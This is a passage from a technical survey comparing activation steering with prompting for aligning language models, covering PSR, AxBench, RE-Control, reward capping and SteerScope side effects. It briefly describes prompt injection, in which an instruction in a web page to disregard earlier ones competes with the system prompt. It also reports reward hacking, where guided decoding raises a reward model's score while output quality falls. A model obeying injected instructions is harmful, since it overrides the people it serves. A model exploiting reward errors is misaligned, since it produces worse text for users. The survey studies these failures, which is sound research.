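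The edits in CAST, MAT-Steer and capping also affect later tokens through the cache, unlike perturbations of the last hidden state. The only direct comparison here between the two kinds of edit is Ashrafi and colleagues' test of CAST on HH-RLHF. It covers one model, and its judges disagree about which method won.

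## Prompting compared with activation steering

Prompting requires no training data, access to the weights or search for the right layer, so perturbing activations is only worthwhile if it offers something that prompting doesn't. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared the two directly, and one of them treats a prompt as a perturbation of activations.

### Prompting as an alignment method

A developer can state a preference as an instruction or demonstrate it with examples. Chat models usually receive standing instructions in a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the user's messages. Prompting a chat model doesn't change its weights, but it relies on earlier fine-tuning that changed them to make the model follow instructions.

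A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may answer a question with a list of further questions. A developer can avoid this with in-context examples, writing a few exchanges in the desired style and putting the user's question last, so that the most likely continuation is another answer in that style. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this with a system prompt and as few as three fixed examples, and reported results that matched some fine-tuned models of the time. They also found that base models and their fine-tuned versions favoured the same next token at most positions and differed mainly in style.

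Ostermann and colleagues point out that prompting is sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples, and that the context length is limited. Heyman and Vandeputte add the risk of prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document overrides the developer's instructions. The model reads all of this text through the same attention mechanism, so an instruction in a web page to disregard earlier ones leaves keys and values in the cache just as the system prompt does. The model learns which to follow only through training.

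An instruction might also fade in a long context because it shares attention with more tokens. If every token had the same query-key product, an instruction of 20 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a context of 200 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 20,000. Trained attention heads can pick out an instruction, so the real loss is probably much smaller. A steering vector isn't diluted in this way, because the developer adds it at full strength to every new token.

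Some behaviours are also hard to put into words. A company may have hundreds of letters in the tone it wants but no short description of that tone. In other cases the rule is easy to write, but the model fails to follow it.

### A prompt as a change to activations

Let $x$ be a user's question and $x'$ the same question with an added instruction, such as one to flatter the user. The model writes a response $y'$ to $x'$. Heyman and Vandeputte then run the model on the same response again, this time after $x$. At a given layer, every response token now has two activations, and the difference between them is the effect of the instruction:

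$$a_t(x', y'_{\le t}) = a_t(x, y'_{\le t}) + u_t.$$

This is true by definition and puts prompting into the same form as steering. With prompting, however, the model itself computes $u_t$ from the instruction and the text so far.

If all the perturbations lie along one direction, then $u_t = c_t v$. If they also have the same length and $c_t$ never changes sign, then $u_t = \lambda v$ at every token, which is fixed steering.

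The second assumption fails. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The large changes tended to occur at sentence boundaries and where the response could turn towards or away from flattery. Heyman and Vandeputte found similarly uneven changes for other traits and models.

Suppose an instruction moves the activations at five successive tokens along $v$ by 8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 2, so a developer might add $2v$ at every token. The first activation then moves a quarter as far as it did with the instruction, and the other four move four times as far. Each of those four ends up 1.5 away from its value with the instruction, whereas without steering it would have been only 0.5 away.

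At layer 16, where the single-layer methods intervened, steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. In later layers, the steered activations were the closer of the two, which suggests that the model partly redistributes a badly placed perturbation.

### Learning the strengths from the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the first assumption and replace the second with a weaker one, that the strength at each token can be read off the activation before steering. They call the result a Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR):

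$$a'_t = a_t + \lambda\, s(a_t)\, v, \qquad s(a_t) = \max(0,\; w \cdot a_t + b).$$

Training finds the direction $v$ and the numbers $w$ and $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The weaker assumption is plausible because a response token can get information from the instruction only through attention, and how much it gets depends on its query, which the model computes from the token's activation.

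The formula resembles MAT-Steer's gated vectors, but the training differs. MAT-Steer's gates learn to open where the activation lacks the desired attribute, while PSR learns to push where a prompt would have pushed. To train one for a personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte:

1. generated 1,000 responses to prompts with an instruction to show the trait;
2. discarded those that a judge model rated as incoherent or lacking the trait;
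3. ran the model on each remaining response without the instruction, and adjusted $v$, $w$ and $b$ until the steered activations came close to the prompted ones.

Because of the second step, PSR imitates only the cases where the prompt worked, so it could in principle do better than the prompt. But it needs a prompt that works at least some of the time. A variant trains the steered model to assign high probability to the successful responses, without requiring the activations to match. Either version can act at one layer or all layers.

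### Personality traits and formatting rules

The first test covered evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. A judge model rated how strongly the responses showed each trait. Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at the strength where steered responses were as coherent as prompted ones. All the steering methods below except the difference of means are the versions that match activations.

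| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR at all layers beat prompting on all three models, though only the lead on Qwen is large. With 20 test questions per trait, a lead of one point means little. In the table, token-specific strengths add about 15 points on average to a trained vector of fixed strength when one layer is steered, but less than one point when all layers are. Steering every layer therefore raised scores more than varying the strength from token to token, perhaps because later layers can redirect a constant perturbation to where it is needed.

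Formatting rules are harder for steering. IFEval contains instructions that a script can check, such as writing without commas or answering in JSON. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the rule, averaged over 12 types of rule. The PSR figures are for the version trained on response probabilities, which did better on this test.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
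|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting and PSR, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Prompting beats all-layer PSR by 4 points on average, and nearly all of that lead comes from Gemma-2-9B. Prompting leads partly because five of the 12 types include a detail that varies, such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "divide the answer into sections" is the same whether the answer needs two sections or three. Without those five types, all-layer PSR leads on three of the four models, but on Gemma-2-9B it still trails by 7 points and produces noticeably less coherent text.

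For several types of rule, training hardly brought the steered activations any closer to the prompted ones. The first assumption, that a single direction is enough, seems to fail for these rules too. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest using several directions for them but have not tested this.

Combining the two methods produced the largest gains. Adding one-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 16 points over the prompt alone. The loss of coherence ranged from negligible on Gemma-2-9B to 6 points on Mistral-7B. Kong and colleagues had also found that RE-Control worked best when combined with a prompt.

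### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares a dozen methods on thousands of concepts. The task is to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer to an unrelated instruction. The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The interventions are at two layers of each model, and each layer has its own set of 500 concepts.

A judge model gives every response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A response with 1, 2 and 2 points scores $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. A strongly steered response therefore can't score well by repeating the concept at the expense of the answer.

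For the prompting method, another language model writes a prompt from a description of the concept. The trained methods are trained on up to 144 examples per concept, half of which are responses that include the concept. For steering methods, Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths on five instructions and score the best strength on five others. The scores below are averages over the two layers tested in each model.

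| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to split activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from existing descriptions of such features. ReFT-r1, their own method, learns a single vector by training the steered model to reproduce the example responses, then adds it at a fixed strength. ReFT-r1 and the difference of means did clearly better at the earlier of the two layers in each model.

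The ranking puts prompting first, fine-tuning second and steering third, but the distinction between the last two is partly a matter of labels. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT, the second-best method, as fine-tuning, although it trains a low-rank edit to the activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Under the definition of steering used elsewhere, LoReFT would count as steering. On the 2B model, it performs as well as prompting.

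Prompting scores about 50% higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while the other methods improve little or get worse. Larger models follow written requests better, which evidently helps prompting more than it helps adding a vector. If the trend continued, prompting's lead would be even larger on today's much larger models, but two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

The benchmark's design favours prompting in some ways and steering in others. Every concept starts as a written description, so none is hard to put into words, and many of the descriptions concern particular words or tokens, which a prompt can name. But the steering methods get training examples and a search over strengths, while the prompt gets neither. Including a few of the same examples in the prompt would have been a natural, stronger baseline.

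### Later results on AxBench

Training methods for steering have improved since then. Several of the AxBench researchers later developed RePS, a training method. HyperSteer trains a separate network that produces the intervention from the prompt and a steering instruction. The scores below, which Heyman and Vandeputte collected or measured, are for layer 20 of both models.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
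|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| One vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Trained vectors, fixed strength, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

PSR outperformed prompting on both models. Its training examples came from a stronger language model rather than the Gemma models' own prompted responses, so PSR could learn from better answers than a prompt would have produced. In the separate ratings for Gemma-2-2B, PSR scored higher than prompting for including the concept (1.06 versus 0.72) but lower for answering the instruction (1.43 versus 1.76). A user of that model who cares more about the answer than the concept would still prefer prompting.

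In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that sparse autoencoders had done poorly because many features had the wrong descriptions. They turned to Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts by topic. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and used the tag as the feature's label. With these labels, steering Gemma-2-9B at layer 17 or 32 came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained behind prompting.

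The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen's method keeps the 50 best matches between features and tags and screens them for features likely to steer well, whereas the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, apparently because the concepts were simpler, and LoRA might have too. The improvement in concept scores is more convincing, since the gap to prompting had mostly closed on that measure. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge model gave some on-topic responses a concept score of zero, so AxBench scores contain errors.

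Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. This matters for judging how well researchers understand activations, but for a developer choosing a method, the training is simply an advantage of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, and describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

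### A rule that models fail to follow

Steering beats prompting most clearly on logic puzzles. Language models often call a valid argument invalid when its conclusion is absurd, as in "All things with fins live in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert." They also often accept invalid arguments whose conclusions are true.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to correct this by making the activations for a real argument resemble those for the same argument with letters in place of the nouns. They trained a small network for each of five or six middle layers. It takes the activation at the last token of the argument and predicts a target activation $\hat{a}$ for the abstract version. The model then processes the argument a second time, with each activation shifted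 towards the target:

$$a'_t = (1 - m_t)\, a_t + m_t\, \hat{a}.$$

The weight $m_t$ rises steadily from zero at the start of the argument to its maximum at the end, so the perturbation $u_t = m_t(\hat{a} - a_t)$ differs from token to token. The method computes the target $\hat{a}$ only once per prompt and layer, however. It uses no reward model and no gradients during generation, so its success provides little evidence about RE-Control.

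The competing prompt told the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) and to ignore whether the statements were plausible, but included no worked examples. Fine-tuning used a variant of LoRA. Maraia and colleagues calculate the scores by multiplying accuracy by one minus the gap in accuracy between arguments where judging by plausibility gives the right answer and arguments where it gives the wrong one. A model that gets 90% of the first kind and 70% of the second right has an accuracy of 80% but a score of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$.

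| Method, English arguments | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 81.65 | 69.92 | 34.25 |
| Steering | 94.99 | 98.25 | 94.77 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.57 | 98.78 | 88.09 |

These figures come from one of three splits of the data. Steering beats prompting by a wide margin on all three models, and it still leads when the arguments are in other languages, although the steering networks were trained only on English. For Qwen in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the lead shrinks to 10 points.

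Prompting would probably have done better if the prompt had told the model to replace the nouns with letters before judging the argument. When Maraia and colleagues gave the models arguments already in that form, the models scored 83 to 85 without steering. A prompt that reliably got the models to do this rewriting might therefore help Gemma and Mistral a great deal, but it would still score lower than steering unless step-by-step reasoning added more.

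The steered models were more accurate on real arguments than the unsteered models were on abstract ones. For Qwen, the ratio of the two accuracies was 1.15. Imitating the activations from abstract arguments can't by itself explain the higher accuracy. A likelier explanation is that training used the correct answers. Each argument's target came from an abstract argument of the same validity that the model had judged correctly, and training pushed the prediction away from arguments of the opposite validity. The small networks may therefore have learned to recognise whether an argument is valid and to steer the model towards that answer.

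Two further results support this reading. A classifier trained on the same last-token activations identified valid English arguments with about 95% accuracy. When Maraia and colleagues trained separate networks for valid and invalid arguments and used the true answer to choose between them, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. If the target activation encodes whether the argument is valid, the method is closer to a trained classifier than to a general way of correcting biased reasoning.

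Steering also lowered the models' accuracy on a multilingual test of general knowledge, sharply on factual subjects and less on formal logic. A developer can switch steering off for factual questions, but then needs a reliable way to identify them.

### Matching the method to the target

Prompting suits targets whose details vary between requests. A prompt can specify three sections for one request and two for the next, whereas a trained vector has no input for that number. Prompting is also very easy to try, and the AxBench scores suggest that it improves more than steering as models get larger.

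Steering compares best with prompting when a developer wants to control a single trait that stays the same across many requests but varies in degree. The developer can collect examples once, then adjust the trait's strength with one number. But difference-of-means vectors, the easiest kind to make, did badly on both traits and concepts. The steering methods that match or beat a prompt need training for each trait, usually at every layer, so they lose much of steering's simplicity.

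When a model understands a rule but doesn't follow it, adding to the prompt may not help, but trained edits to its activations can. Training these edits requires labelled examples, which can also be used to fine-tune the model. In the logic test, fine-tuning did slightly better than steering on two of the three models.

A broad preference for helpful and harmless answers is easy to describe but, unlike a single trait, calls for different behaviour in different conversations. None of the benchmarks here tests this preference. The closest evidence is still Kong and colleagues' comparison of prompting with RE-Control.

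## How activation perturbation fails

RE-Control's value network only estimates a reward model's score, which is itself only an estimate of human judgement. A perturbation can therefore raise the network's prediction without raising the reward, or raise the reward while making the text worse. Measuring the average reward can reveal only the first failure. Even a perturbation that improves the text in the intended way can damage abilities that the reward model doesn't measure.

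### Pushing the state too far

Kong and colleagues varied RE-Control's step size $\alpha$ and number of updates $n$ on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts with Vicuna-7B. The average reward rose with the step size and then fell. They attribute the fall to the perturbation being computed less accurately when the steps are large.

For example, suppose the predicted value is highest at one point and falls by half the squared distance from that point. Each update then multiplies the distance by $1 - \alpha$. From a distance of 1, five updates with $\alpha = 0.5$ leave the state about 0.03 from the best point. With $\alpha = 2.5$, every update overshoots by more than the last, and the state is about 7.6 away after five updates.

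As the number of updates $n$ increased, the reward rose, fell and then rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero. Kong and colleagues suggest that the state had left one local optimum and was moving towards another. They treat the drops in diversity and coherence as evidence of reward over-optimisation. A developer who looked only at the reward would mistake the second rise for an improvement.

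The diversity score multiplies the shares of two-token, three-token and four-token sequences in a response that are unique. If a 128-token response repeats one 20-token sentence throughout, each share is about 0.16 and the score is about 0.004. A response can therefore score near zero even if the repeated sentence is grammatical and sensible.

The three-token example used earlier for RE-Control suggests how a large perturbation causes this repetition. The state was $(1, 0)$, the gradient was $(-0.5, 1)$, and two updates with $\alpha = 0.5$ gave token C a probability of 0.51. Twenty updates along the same gradient would give $u = (-5, 10)$ and make C over a million times as likely as B. After C, the model's next state was $(0, 1)$. If the gradient were still similar, the perturbation would again be much larger than the state, and the sampler would draw C again. Because the prompt affects the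 next token only through the state, it would also lose nearly all its influence, which is consistent with the drop in coherence.

Ashrafi and colleagues ran a similar study of Pref-CTRL with Hermes3-8B on HH-RLHF. The average reward peaked at about $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 updates, changed little near those values, and fell beyond them. At the same settings, diversity was 0.87 and coherence 0.56, about the same as for RE-Control, so repetitive text did not cause this peak. They plotted only the reward, so the study does not show where the text starts to deteriorate as $\alpha$ and the number of updates increase.

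Both groups warn that the settings need careful tuning, and Ashrafi and colleagues add that the best values may differ between domains. Kong and colleagues choose the settings with the highest sum of reward, diversity and coherence, which only partly protects against repetitive or incoherent text. For Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, RE-Control's test scores add up to 7.62, of which reward contributes 6.21. Settings that produced text with no diversity or coherence would rank higher if the reward model scored that text above 7.62. Requiring a minimum diversity and coherence, then choosing the highest reward among the settings that pass, would prevent this.

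### When reward rises and quality falls

If a perturbation lowers the true quality of a response by 1 point and raises the reward model's error by 1.5, the measured reward goes up by 0.5. A developer cannot detect the drop in quality from the measured reward, and so needs a separate measure of quality.

Guided decoding has the same problem. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names two failures that can occur as the weight on the reward increases. In over-steering, the output degenerates and the reward falls. In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while a separate judge's ratings fall.

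Qwen3-8B showed reward hacking when decoded with ARGS. The model answered 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts at four reward weights from 0.5 to 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with those of the unmodified model. There was no sign of hacking at 0.5. At higher weights, the average reward increased, but GPT-4 preferred the unmodified model's answer in more than 60% of comparisons.

Too many updates can reduce the diversity and coherence of RE-Control's output almost to zero. This may be because RE-Control, unlike ARGS, isn't limited to the language model's ten most likely tokens.

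Wang and colleagues then capped the reward that ARGS could assign to a token. Caps of 5 and 2 lowered the average reward, but at the larger weights GPT-4 rated the answers higher than those of uncapped ARGS. With the cap of 2, reward hacking did not occur even at the larger weights.

Bounding the reward helps because it limits how far the ideal distribution under the KL-regularised objective can move from the original model. If all rewards lie between 0 and $B$, this distribution multiplies each response's original probability by a factor between 1 and $e^{B/\beta}$ and then rescales. No response can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the original model, so the KL divergence from that model is at most $B/\beta$.

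Capping the reward would not protect RE-Control in the same way. Its perturbation depends on the slope of the value function, and a function that stays between 0 and 1 can still be steep. A cap on the length of $u_t$ would work better. Since the perturbation adds $w_y \cdot u_t$ to each token's logit, the divergence at one step satisfies

$$D_{KL} \;\le\; \max_y\,(w_y \cdot u_t) - \min_y\,(w_y \cdot u_t) \;\le\; 2\,\lVert u_t \rVert \max_y \lVert w_y \rVert.$$

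RE-Control fixes $\alpha$ and $n$ but not the length of the gradient, so it does not guarantee a limit on the total change to the activations. Plug and Play Language Models can normalise every gradient step to the same length, which limits the total change to $\alpha n$. RE-Control could do the same, though Kong and colleagues did not try it.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the bounded reward that serves the user best is all-or-nothing. Responses above a threshold get $B$ and those below it get 0. The threshold for each prompt equals the average benefit the user gets from the model guided by this reward. In their example, the original model gives the user's preferred answer with probability 0.1. Guiding it with the user's true values of 1 and 2 raises this to 0.23, and replacing those values with 0 and 3 raises it to 0.69. For practical use, they smooth the step into an S-shaped curve.

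With this change, ARGS and controlled decoding won or tied an average of 66.8% of GPT-4 comparisons with their unchanged versions. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would each score 67% if a third of comparisons were ties. Average rewards also rose, by 0.10 to 0.32. All these tests used guided decoding, so it is unclear whether the change would help a method that follows gradients.

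### A value function that gives no useful guidance

RE-Control's value network may also fail to learn anything useful for choosing the next token. Wang and colleagues found this problem in controlled decoding, using a value network that also read the last hidden state. The network worked with Qwen3-8B but not with Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table shows average rewards before any reshaping.

| Model and dataset | Unmodified model | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
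|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | No improvement |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | No improvement |

ARGS improved Llama3-8B considerably, so better responses were within the model's reach. The learned network simply did not help to find them.

Wang and colleagues used HH-RLHF to look for the cause. They had Llama3-8B write ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts, scored these with the reward model Skywork-Llama, and trained the network on the scores. The average reward fell faster as they gave the network's predictions more weight, and the drop was noticeable even at small weights. When they trained the network again on UltraRM's scores for the same responses, the results were more stable, but the best setting raised the reward by only 0.06, which they regard as indistinguishable from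 noise.

Doubling the training data, changing the learning rate and changing the network design all failed to help. The designs tried included the one that had worked with Qwen3-8B and designs from earlier work such as the RE-Control paper. Inexperience with these networks probably does not explain the failure, since Lingkai Kong, a lead author of RE-Control, also co-authored this study.

They conclude that the network gave no meaningful estimate of the expected reward, but they inferred this from the reward after decoding and did not measure the accuracy of the network's predictions. They suggest this may be because Llama3-8B's responses to the test prompts differed too much from its responses to the training prompts. ARGS avoids this problem by applying the reward model directly to each candidate.

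The result also matters for RE-Control, which the study did not test. Controlled decoding only requires the network to rank a few candidates correctly, whereas RE-Control also requires the network's gradient to be right in a 4,096-dimensional space. A network can have the wrong gradient even when its predictions are accurate, and if those predictions contain no information about the next token, there is no reason to expect their gradient to contain any. The text would stay almost unchanged if the network's output barely varied with the state, while a network that had fitted noise would push the state in an arbitrary direction.

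However, at least one value network did help Llama3-8B. With RE-Control, Kong and colleagues raised the model's win rate on SHP by 14.7 points, too large a gain to dismiss as chance. SHP has 349,000 training examples, so they may have trained on far more prompts, though with one response each. They also used a different reward model than Wang and colleagues did in their SHP test. Without an experiment that varies these factors separately, it is impossible to tell which one made the difference.

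A network can have a low prediction error on held-out prompts and still have the problem. Suppose 80% of the variation in reward comes from differences between prompts and 20% from differences between responses to the same prompt. A network that only distinguished easy prompts from hard ones would explain the 80% but give no information about which token to choose next.

A better check is to sample several responses to each held-out prompt and see whether the value network's predictions partway through each response rank them in the order of their actual rewards. Guessing would order half of the pairs correctly. The developer can then apply a small perturbation and check that the actual reward rises, not just the predicted reward. If either check fails, the developer can consider AISP, which needs no value network.

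Kong and colleagues suggest two changes for future work that might also help. One is to train a value network on each layer and use the layer with the highest accuracy on held-out data. The other is to restrict the perturbation to a small subspace of the hidden state. If that subspace contained the directions in which natural states vary most, the training data would better determine the value network's slope there. But this restriction would not help if the network had learned only to recognise prompts.

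### Damage to other abilities

A perturbation that adds a desired quality can also make answers less relevant, less accurate or less safe. Yang and colleagues measured these side effects with SteerScope, their set of tests for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. They used each method to add one of 500 concepts to answers to unrelated instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

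Eleven further measures recorded side effects. They covered:

- relevance to the instruction, fluency and compliance with formatting rules;
- knowledge, language understanding and mathematics;
- truthfulness and two forms of social bias;
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

For each of the eleven measures, Yang and colleagues calculated how much worse the steered model did than the unsteered one, as a share of the measure's full range, and then averaged the results. An average of 0.10 means that the measures got worse by a tenth of their range.

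No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects on average. PSR at all layers, which had beaten prompting on AxBench, raised the concept score by 1.20 with average side effects of 0.11 on the 2B model, and by 1.30 with average side effects of 0.12 on the 9B model.

The next table shows some of the results for the 2B model on English prompts, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All changes are on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the prompts were in four other languages.

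| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 82% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

PSR at all layers expressed the concept about a third more strongly than prompting did, but it reduced relevance by over four times as much. Some loss is probably unavoidable when a model has to work an unrelated concept into an answer, and prompting caused some too. The difference of means did worst, reducing relevance and fluency by nearly as much as it increased concept expression.

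The average side effect depends on how much weight each measure gets, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When they drew the weights uniformly, more than 99.8% of cases had no method that beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When a few measures carried almost all the weight, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

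Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the concept, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement, so a general loss of quality can't explain every side effect. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that directions for different concepts overlap, so that adding a vector for one concept also moves the activation along the others. For example, if a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.2 along another concept's direction, adding it at strength 10 also moves the activation by 2 along that direction.

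A method's rank can also depend on the test. On the 9B model, methods that did well on one measure usually did well on others, but rankings by refusal of harmless requests had a weak or negative correlation with most other rankings. A test of knowledge or fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether steering has made a model too cautious.

SteerScope includes both fixed and dynamic methods, but neither RE-Control nor Pref-CTRL. The most similar method it includes is ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a learned nonlinear function in ten small steps. On English prompts with the 2B model, ODESteer raised the overall score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2. This poor result shows that a nonlinear function and several gradient steps don't guarantee a strong effect. It doesn't show that RE-Control would fail, because ODESteer learns from examples with and without a concept rather than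 from rewards, and here it acted at layer 20.

Yang and colleagues' review of earlier work includes two narrower studies. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) examines, from nine safety perspectives, how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) examines how steering with features trades off a model's abilities against the behaviour a developer wants. Steering can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

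The main tests of RE-Control and Pref-CTRL measured reward, win rate, diversity and coherence, but not knowledge, mathematics or the refusal of harmless requests. A value network trained on conversations might well cause errors in calculations or code. Because RE-Control acts only on the last hidden state, a developer can switch it off between any two tokens without leaving an altered cache, though the tokens it has already changed would remain in the text.

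### Weaknesses in the tests

Kong et al. and Ashrafi et al. both score the finished responses with the same reward model they used to train the value network. A rise in this score shows that the optimisation worked, but not that another reward model or a person would rate the responses higher. Pref-CTRL's average reward exceeded RE-Control's by 0.05 to 0.20 in the four main settings. For gaps of this size, the usual formula for converting rewards into preferences predicts that people would choose Pref-CTRL's response only 51% to 55% of the time.

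Wang and colleagues measured how much reward models disagree. Qwen3-8B wrote ten responses to each of 300 HH-RLHF prompts, and three models ranked them.

| Reward models compared | Pairs ranked in opposite order | Prompts with the same top response |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Random rankings | 50% | 10% |

UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen agree somewhat more than two random rankings would. If their scores were normally distributed, a disagreement rate of 40.3% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.3. Choosing a response one standard deviation better by Skywork-Qwen's score would then improve UltraRM's score by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Optimising beyond the original model's usual responses could reduce this gain further, because it tends to exploit errors specific to the guiding model.

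Using a separate language model as judge avoids this circularity, but that model makes its own errors. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Random errors make real differences look smaller. If a judge reversed one verdict in five at random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 56%, and a true lead of ten points between two methods would shrink to six. A consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, is worse because it can create a difference where none exists, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. The size of Pref-CTRL's lead also varied widely across its three judges.

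SteerScope relies on ratings from GPT-4o-mini in the same format as AxBench. There, five people rated 30 responses each. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and their ratings correlated with one another's at 0.57. The judge was therefore about as consistent with people as they were with one another, but neither correlation is high.

The responses in these tests are also short, with limits of 128 tokens for RE-Control and 256 for Pref-CTRL. SteerScope limited responses to 128 tokens when rating concept expression, relevance and fluency, and to 1,024 for mathematics and formatting rules. Each test scores a single reply, even when the prompt contains earlier turns of a conversation. Ashrafi and colleagues acknowledge that long contexts and multi-turn conversations may require changes to the method.

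Reasoning models are a harder case, since they may write thousands of tokens before giving an answer. A value network trained on 128-token responses would have to score states from much later in a response than any in its training data. RE-Control would also perturb every step of the reasoning, although the final reward may depend mostly on whether the answer is right. Yang and colleagues list one method designed for reasoning models, FlowSteer, which steers them towards shorter reasoning, but they did not include it among the 23 methods they tested.

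Most of the evidence also comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested the larger Gemma 2 27B, but only with ARGS and its variants. Their results with Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B show that a value network can succeed on one model and fail on another of the same size, so a good result on a small model does not guarantee a good result on a larger one.
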